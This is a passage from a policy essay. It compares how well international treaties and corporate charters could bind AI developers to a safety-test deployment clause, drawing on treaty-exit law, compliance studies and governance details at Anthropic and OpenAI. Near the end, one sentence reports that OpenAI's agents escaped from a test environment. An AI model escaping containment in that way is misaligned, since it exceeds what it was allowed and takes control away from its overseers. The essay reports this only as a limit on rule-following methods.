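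The treaty's greatest potential advantage is its reach, because a company's charter binds only that company. Voluntary pledges are not binding. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they made to the American government. Their average score for protecting their models' weights, the files an intruder would need to copy a model, was 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. The scores rely on what companies disclose, so some may do more than they reveal.

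A treaty's reach matters because companies usually break safety promises to keep up with rivals that never made them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims in its stock market filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to improve AI. A treaty could ease that pressure by binding the rivals too, which no company charter can do. So far this is only a possibility, because the one binding international AI treaty is not yet in force and China has not signed it.

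The argument therefore fails as a general claim about treaties. It is more plausible that a treaty including the main rivals would give each of them less reason to break its promise, even if its enforcement were weak.

### One clause in four settings

Suppose a treaty body and a company each have a charter containing the clause "shall not deploy a system that fails the agreed safety test". A new model narrowly fails, a rival outside the arrangement has just released something better, and the most powerful member or shareholder wants to deploy at once. The clause does not specify who agrees the test, so each organisation follows its ordinary rules.

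Under a CERN-type treaty, twenty-five states own the laboratory that has built the model. The powerful member cannot deploy the model alone, and leaving would take at least a year and still not give it the model. Its best course is to persuade the council to adopt an easier test. This would be an ordinary decision, which needs only a simple majority and could pass with as few as seven votes. CERN's council normally meets four times a year, so the wait would be three months at most.

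An outvoted state could first ask the council to settle the dispute and then sue the states that voted for the change at the International Court of Justice. The court can order temporary measures within weeks. But the outvoted state would have to show that the council had misused its power to choose the test, which is harder than showing that it had ignored a test.

Under an IAEA-type treaty, each government promises that its companies will not deploy a model that fails a test run by inspectors. A powerful member could leave immediately, because the IAEA's statute has no waiting period. American practice supports a president's power to withdraw alone from a treaty that the Senate approved, so the president might be able to take the United States out without Congress. The other members could sue over a deployment made before the withdrawal, but not after it. If the duty were in a separate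 agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member would have to give three months' notice before leaving.

Suppose a company resembles Anthropic and has seven directors, four of them elected by a trust. The founders control most other shareholder votes. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, the board decides which test counts and can change the test in one meeting. To do so, the founders' side would need the vote of one trust-elected director. If one of the trust's seats were empty, the board could split three to three, and the chief executive, who is a founder, could break the tie. One of the trust's seats was empty for at least four months of 2026. The trust could replace the directors afterwards, but the model would already be in use.

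Shareholders with $2 million of stock could sue, though a court would probably defer to the directors. Their case would be stronger if the board kept the old test and deployed anyway. Delaware law lets a shareholder ask a court to stop an act beyond the company's powers, and lets the attorney general seek an order against unauthorised business. The public cannot enforce the trust's own agreement. According to an account quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the company listed, only the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders can.

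At a company like OpenAI, which is overseen by a nonprofit and an attorney general, management could also adopt an easier test, but the nonprofit's safety committee could still halt the release. If the committee agreed, or at least did not object, management could deploy the same day. The largest outside shareholder has no vote on the matter.

If the committee refused, the nonprofit's board could apparently replace the committee's members without telling California. It could also reduce the committee's powers, but the memorandum requires advance notice of any material change to them, though it doesn't specify how much notice. California's attorney general could then sue under the memorandum, and Delaware's could sue for breach of the directors' duties to the charity.

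| | Easiest lawful route | Consents needed | Shortest time | Shortest time if the charter itself sets out the test | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN-type treaty | The council adopts an easier test | A simple majority, as few as 7 of 25 states | One meeting, up to three months away | About four months, if all 25 states accept an amendment | An outvoted state |
| IAEA-type treaty | The member leaves | That member's government | One day | One day | Nobody, for a deployment after the exit |
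| Company with a trust | The board adopts an easier test | Four of seven directors | One day | About three weeks, with at least six people | Shareholders with $2 million of stock |
| Company under a nonprofit and an attorney general | Management adopts an easier test | Management and the nonprofit's safety committee | One day | At least 21 days, with the nonprofit's approval and a shareholder vote | Two attorneys general, and shareholders |

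The results depend heavily on the word "agreed". If the council or board can revise the test, it can escape the clause under three of the four charters without amending the text. Putting the test in the charter makes a large difference at the CERN-type laboratory, where every government would have to accept an amendment, but less difference at the two companies. A listed company would need about three weeks to notify its shareholders and hold a vote. California's 21 days might run longer, because the state's Attorney General can treat a notice as not yet filed until it includes every material fact.

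The IAEA-type treaty does worst because the experiment tests whether it can bind its most powerful member. It would bind a small state much more effectively, since a country that relied on the other members for chips or for access to their models would lose too much by leaving.

### When a lawful exit is too slow

The experiment covers only lawful routes. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If one country lost a lead of that size to the other, a government that had to wait more than a year to leave might break the treaty instead. It would probably deny doing so, and the other members would find out later than if it had given notice.

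The government might also claim that the treaty no longer binds it. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, provided the parties did not foresee the change and it radically alters what they still have to do. Finke thinks a likely example is a country outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. This example seems doubtful, because anyone drafting an AI treaty would foresee it. Helfer (2005) also points out in *Exiting Treaties* that such claims are interpreted narrowly in international law.

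Helfer describes a trade-off in how easy a treaty is to leave. If leaving is easy, more states will join and they may promise more, but each has less reason to rely on the others. If leaving is too hard, some states will stay out, and members may cheat when complying becomes more burdensome. Finke's proposed notice period of four months would make leaving relatively easy, since it is shorter than about 70% of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

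### Do states keep only the promises that cost them little?

Governments comply with most of their treaties. In the early 1990s a group of scholars concluded from this that treaties need little enforcement, and that most violations come from vague wording or a lack of means. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that governments choose which treaties to sign. They compared these governments to a school orchestra that had cut its rehearsals but still made few mistakes, because it had switched to easier music.

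They measure a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state can gain by cheating. Suppose a state gains *G* by cheating once and then loses *L* in each later period while the others punish it. If each period counts for *δ* times as much as the one before, a punishment lasting *T* periods deters cheating only if

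*G* ≤ *L*(*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δᵀ*).

In an example from Downs and colleagues, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty, and *δ* is 0.95. Two periods of punishment are enough to support a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, but even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

AI could make the condition much harder to meet, because a government that expected the AI race to be over soon would care much less about later punishment. With *δ* at 0.95, the sum in brackets can reach 19, so permanent punishment deters any state whose gain from cheating is less than 19 times its loss per period. With *δ* at 0.5, the sum never exceeds 1, so even permanent punishment would not deter a state whose gain from cheating was greater than its loss in one period.

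Arms control offers some support for this view. SALT II, a 1979 nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set stricter limits, and its members broke them. A Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. The main evidence against this view is the deep arms cuts agreed around the end of the Cold War, which had little enforcement. Downs and colleagues accept that deep agreements with little enforcement exist, but doubt that these cuts were as deep as they look, since the Soviet Union was collapsing.

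People could therefore learn little about an AI treaty from a good compliance record unless they also knew how hard its safety test was. If every leading model passed, governments could obey the treaty without changing anything. The thought experiment's clause matters only when it stops a country's best company from releasing its best model, which is also when the gain from cheating is largest.

### Evidence that signing changes behaviour

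Treaties may still have some effect of their own. The International Monetary Fund's Article VIII commits governments not to restrict payments for things like imports. The political scientist Beth Simmons estimated in 2000 that accepting it made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) argued that many of the countries that accepted the article would have avoided restrictions anyway. The paper's model allowed for hidden differences between these countries and the rest, which reduced the estimate to 13 points.

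Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that most of the drop came from other choices in von Stein's model, such as how it handled time. When they changed only the allowance for hidden differences, the estimated effect in the first year after a country's last restriction fell from 13.7 points to 9.8. They also argued that a treaty can both attract governments that already mean to comply and give them a reputation to protect if they are later tempted to stop.

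Both sides found that the commitment had an effect, which counts against the view that treaties are only for show. But an effect of 10 to 27 percentage points is modest, and governments are much less tempted to restrict payments than to seek a lead in AI.

Formal withdrawal is uncommon. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5%, had lost a member. Some of those members left because they were replacing an old agreement with a newer one. But the count leaves out threats to leave, and it doesn't show how many states stayed in and cheated.

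Hardly anyone has compared AI treaties with company governance directly. Tech Policy Press comes close, describing a gap between international bodies that have expertise but no authority over AI companies and companies that have no international obligations. Gadinis (2026), in slides for a law class, argues that the corporate form gives directors discretion without specifying how they should use it. A flat ban on deploying a model that fails a test would be much stricter than Anthropic's present mission clause, and adopting one could do more for safety than moving the clause's existing wording into a treaty.

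### When durability preserves a mistake

The value of a durable rule depends on the test it protects. If the founders chose a test that missed a danger, a strict amendment rule would keep that test in place, and a model that passed it would look safer than it was. A test that was too strict would hold back useful systems and give members a reason to leave.

The case for a rigid rule depends on what share of proposed changes would be bad and how much harm they would do. Suppose a fraction *h* of proposals would wrongly loosen the test, each doing harm *H*, and the rest would correct a mistake, each doing good *B*. Blocking every change is better than allowing every change if *hH* is greater than (1 − *h*)*B*. If a wrongful loosening does ten times as much harm as a correction does good, blocking is better whenever more than one proposal in eleven is harmful. If the harm and the good are equal,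 more than half would have to be harmful.

People who expect a bad loosening to end in catastrophe will therefore favour a rigid rule. But a correction could also prevent a catastrophe if it made the test cover a danger it had missed, so *B* might be as large as *H*. The answer also changes over time. During a race, most proposals to change the test would probably come from people who wanted to deploy something, while in a calmer period more might come from researchers who had found a flaw.

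Members of arms control treaties have sometimes come to regard the rules as out of date. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, thirty years after signing it, arguing that it prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states. It is still debatable whether the treaty was obsolete or merely inconvenient. Helfer found that 14% of the treaties concluded between 1945 and 1949 had lost at least one member by 2004, a much higher share than for recent treaties. He suggests that treaties may have a "shelf life".

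A flexible rule can go out of date too. OpenAI can rewrite its Preparedness Framework whenever it likes. It promises in the framework to review it at least once a year, but it doesn't have to change it by a fixed date. By September 2026 the company had not updated it for 17 months, according to Not For Private Gain. The framework contained no safeguards for models with critical capabilities, because OpenAI had planned to add them before it built one. When the company judged that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, it had to work out the safeguards as it went.

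Drafters can avoid part of the problem by entrenching in the charter who sets the test, how they stay independent, and how often they must review it, while leaving the test itself to them. Drafters could also make the test easier to tighten than to loosen, as they could with a limit on computing power. Finke suggests restricting dangerous capabilities directly, such as the ability to replicate without human help. Such a rule would not go out of date as quickly as a limit on computing power, but nobody can yet measure these capabilities in a way that developers could not game.

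### Carrying a treaty into national law

Governments could also write the treaty's safety duty into their own laws, which regulators and courts would then apply to companies. European integration worked this way. Downs and colleagues note that as members of the European Community took on deeper commitments, they strengthened its court and let Community law take effect in their own legal systems.

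The result for the IAEA-type treaty would be different if Congress had passed a law banning the deployment of any model that failed the test. The president could still leave the treaty in a day, but the company could not legally deploy the model until Congress repealed the law, which would take majorities in both houses and probably months. In the meantime, a regulator could go to court to enforce the law.

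How a country joins an agreement also affects how reliable its commitment is. Opinio Juris' *Creating Strong International Commitments* (2008) argues that international agreements that Congress passes as ordinary laws are more reliable than treaties that go only to the Senate, partly because they can be harder for one branch of government to undo. In Britain, the Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that ministers could not start the country's withdrawal from the European Union without an act of Parliament.

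The law would have to state the duty in full, because if it only required companies to obey the treaty, a court might decide that the duty ended when the country left. *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* (Helfer, 2019) treats as unresolved whether treaty obligations end in domestic law as well as international law after an exit. The government could also keep the law but not enforce it, so Congress would need to let others sue, such as state attorneys general.

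National law would do little to restrain a rival abroad. The rival's government would have to pass a similar law and apply it honestly, and outsiders could not easily tell whether it had, so the treaty's inspectors would still be needed.

California's SB 53 penalises large developers that break their own published safety frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and with European rules. Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. The older framework commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators and covers models it uses internally, while the newer one says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input and mostly covers models it releases. A company that can be penalised for breaking its own rules has a reason to write weaker ones. A treaty or a regulator could prevent this by setting a minimum test for every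 company.

Trade law offers a way to stop powerful members from blocking a finding against them. Before 1995, either side in a trade dispute could veto the panel's report. Since then, the report has taken effect unless every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agrees to reject it. If an AI inspectorate's test results worked the same way, a country whose model had failed would need the consent of every other member to overturn the result. But powerful members can still obstruct in other ways. The United States refused to approve new judges for the WTO's appeals body, leaving it unable to hear cases since December 2019.

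*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states use AI agents designed to follow instructions unless they would breach a chosen treaty. Such agents might reduce the need for intrusive inspections, and they could make a breach harder to organise if governments and companies relied on them for most of their work. Other treaty members would still have to confirm that a state was using these agents and had not retrained them. Methods for making models follow rules are also imperfect, as OpenAI found when its agents escaped from a test environment.

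A company could also put the treaty's test in its own charter. The charter would still apply if the company's government left the treaty, and the treaty would still bind the government if the company amended its charter. Suppose that, under pressure, there were a 30% chance that the government would leave the treaty and a 20% chance that the company would amend its charter. If these were independent, the chance of both happening would be 6%. In practice it would be higher, because a rival's lead would put pressure on both.
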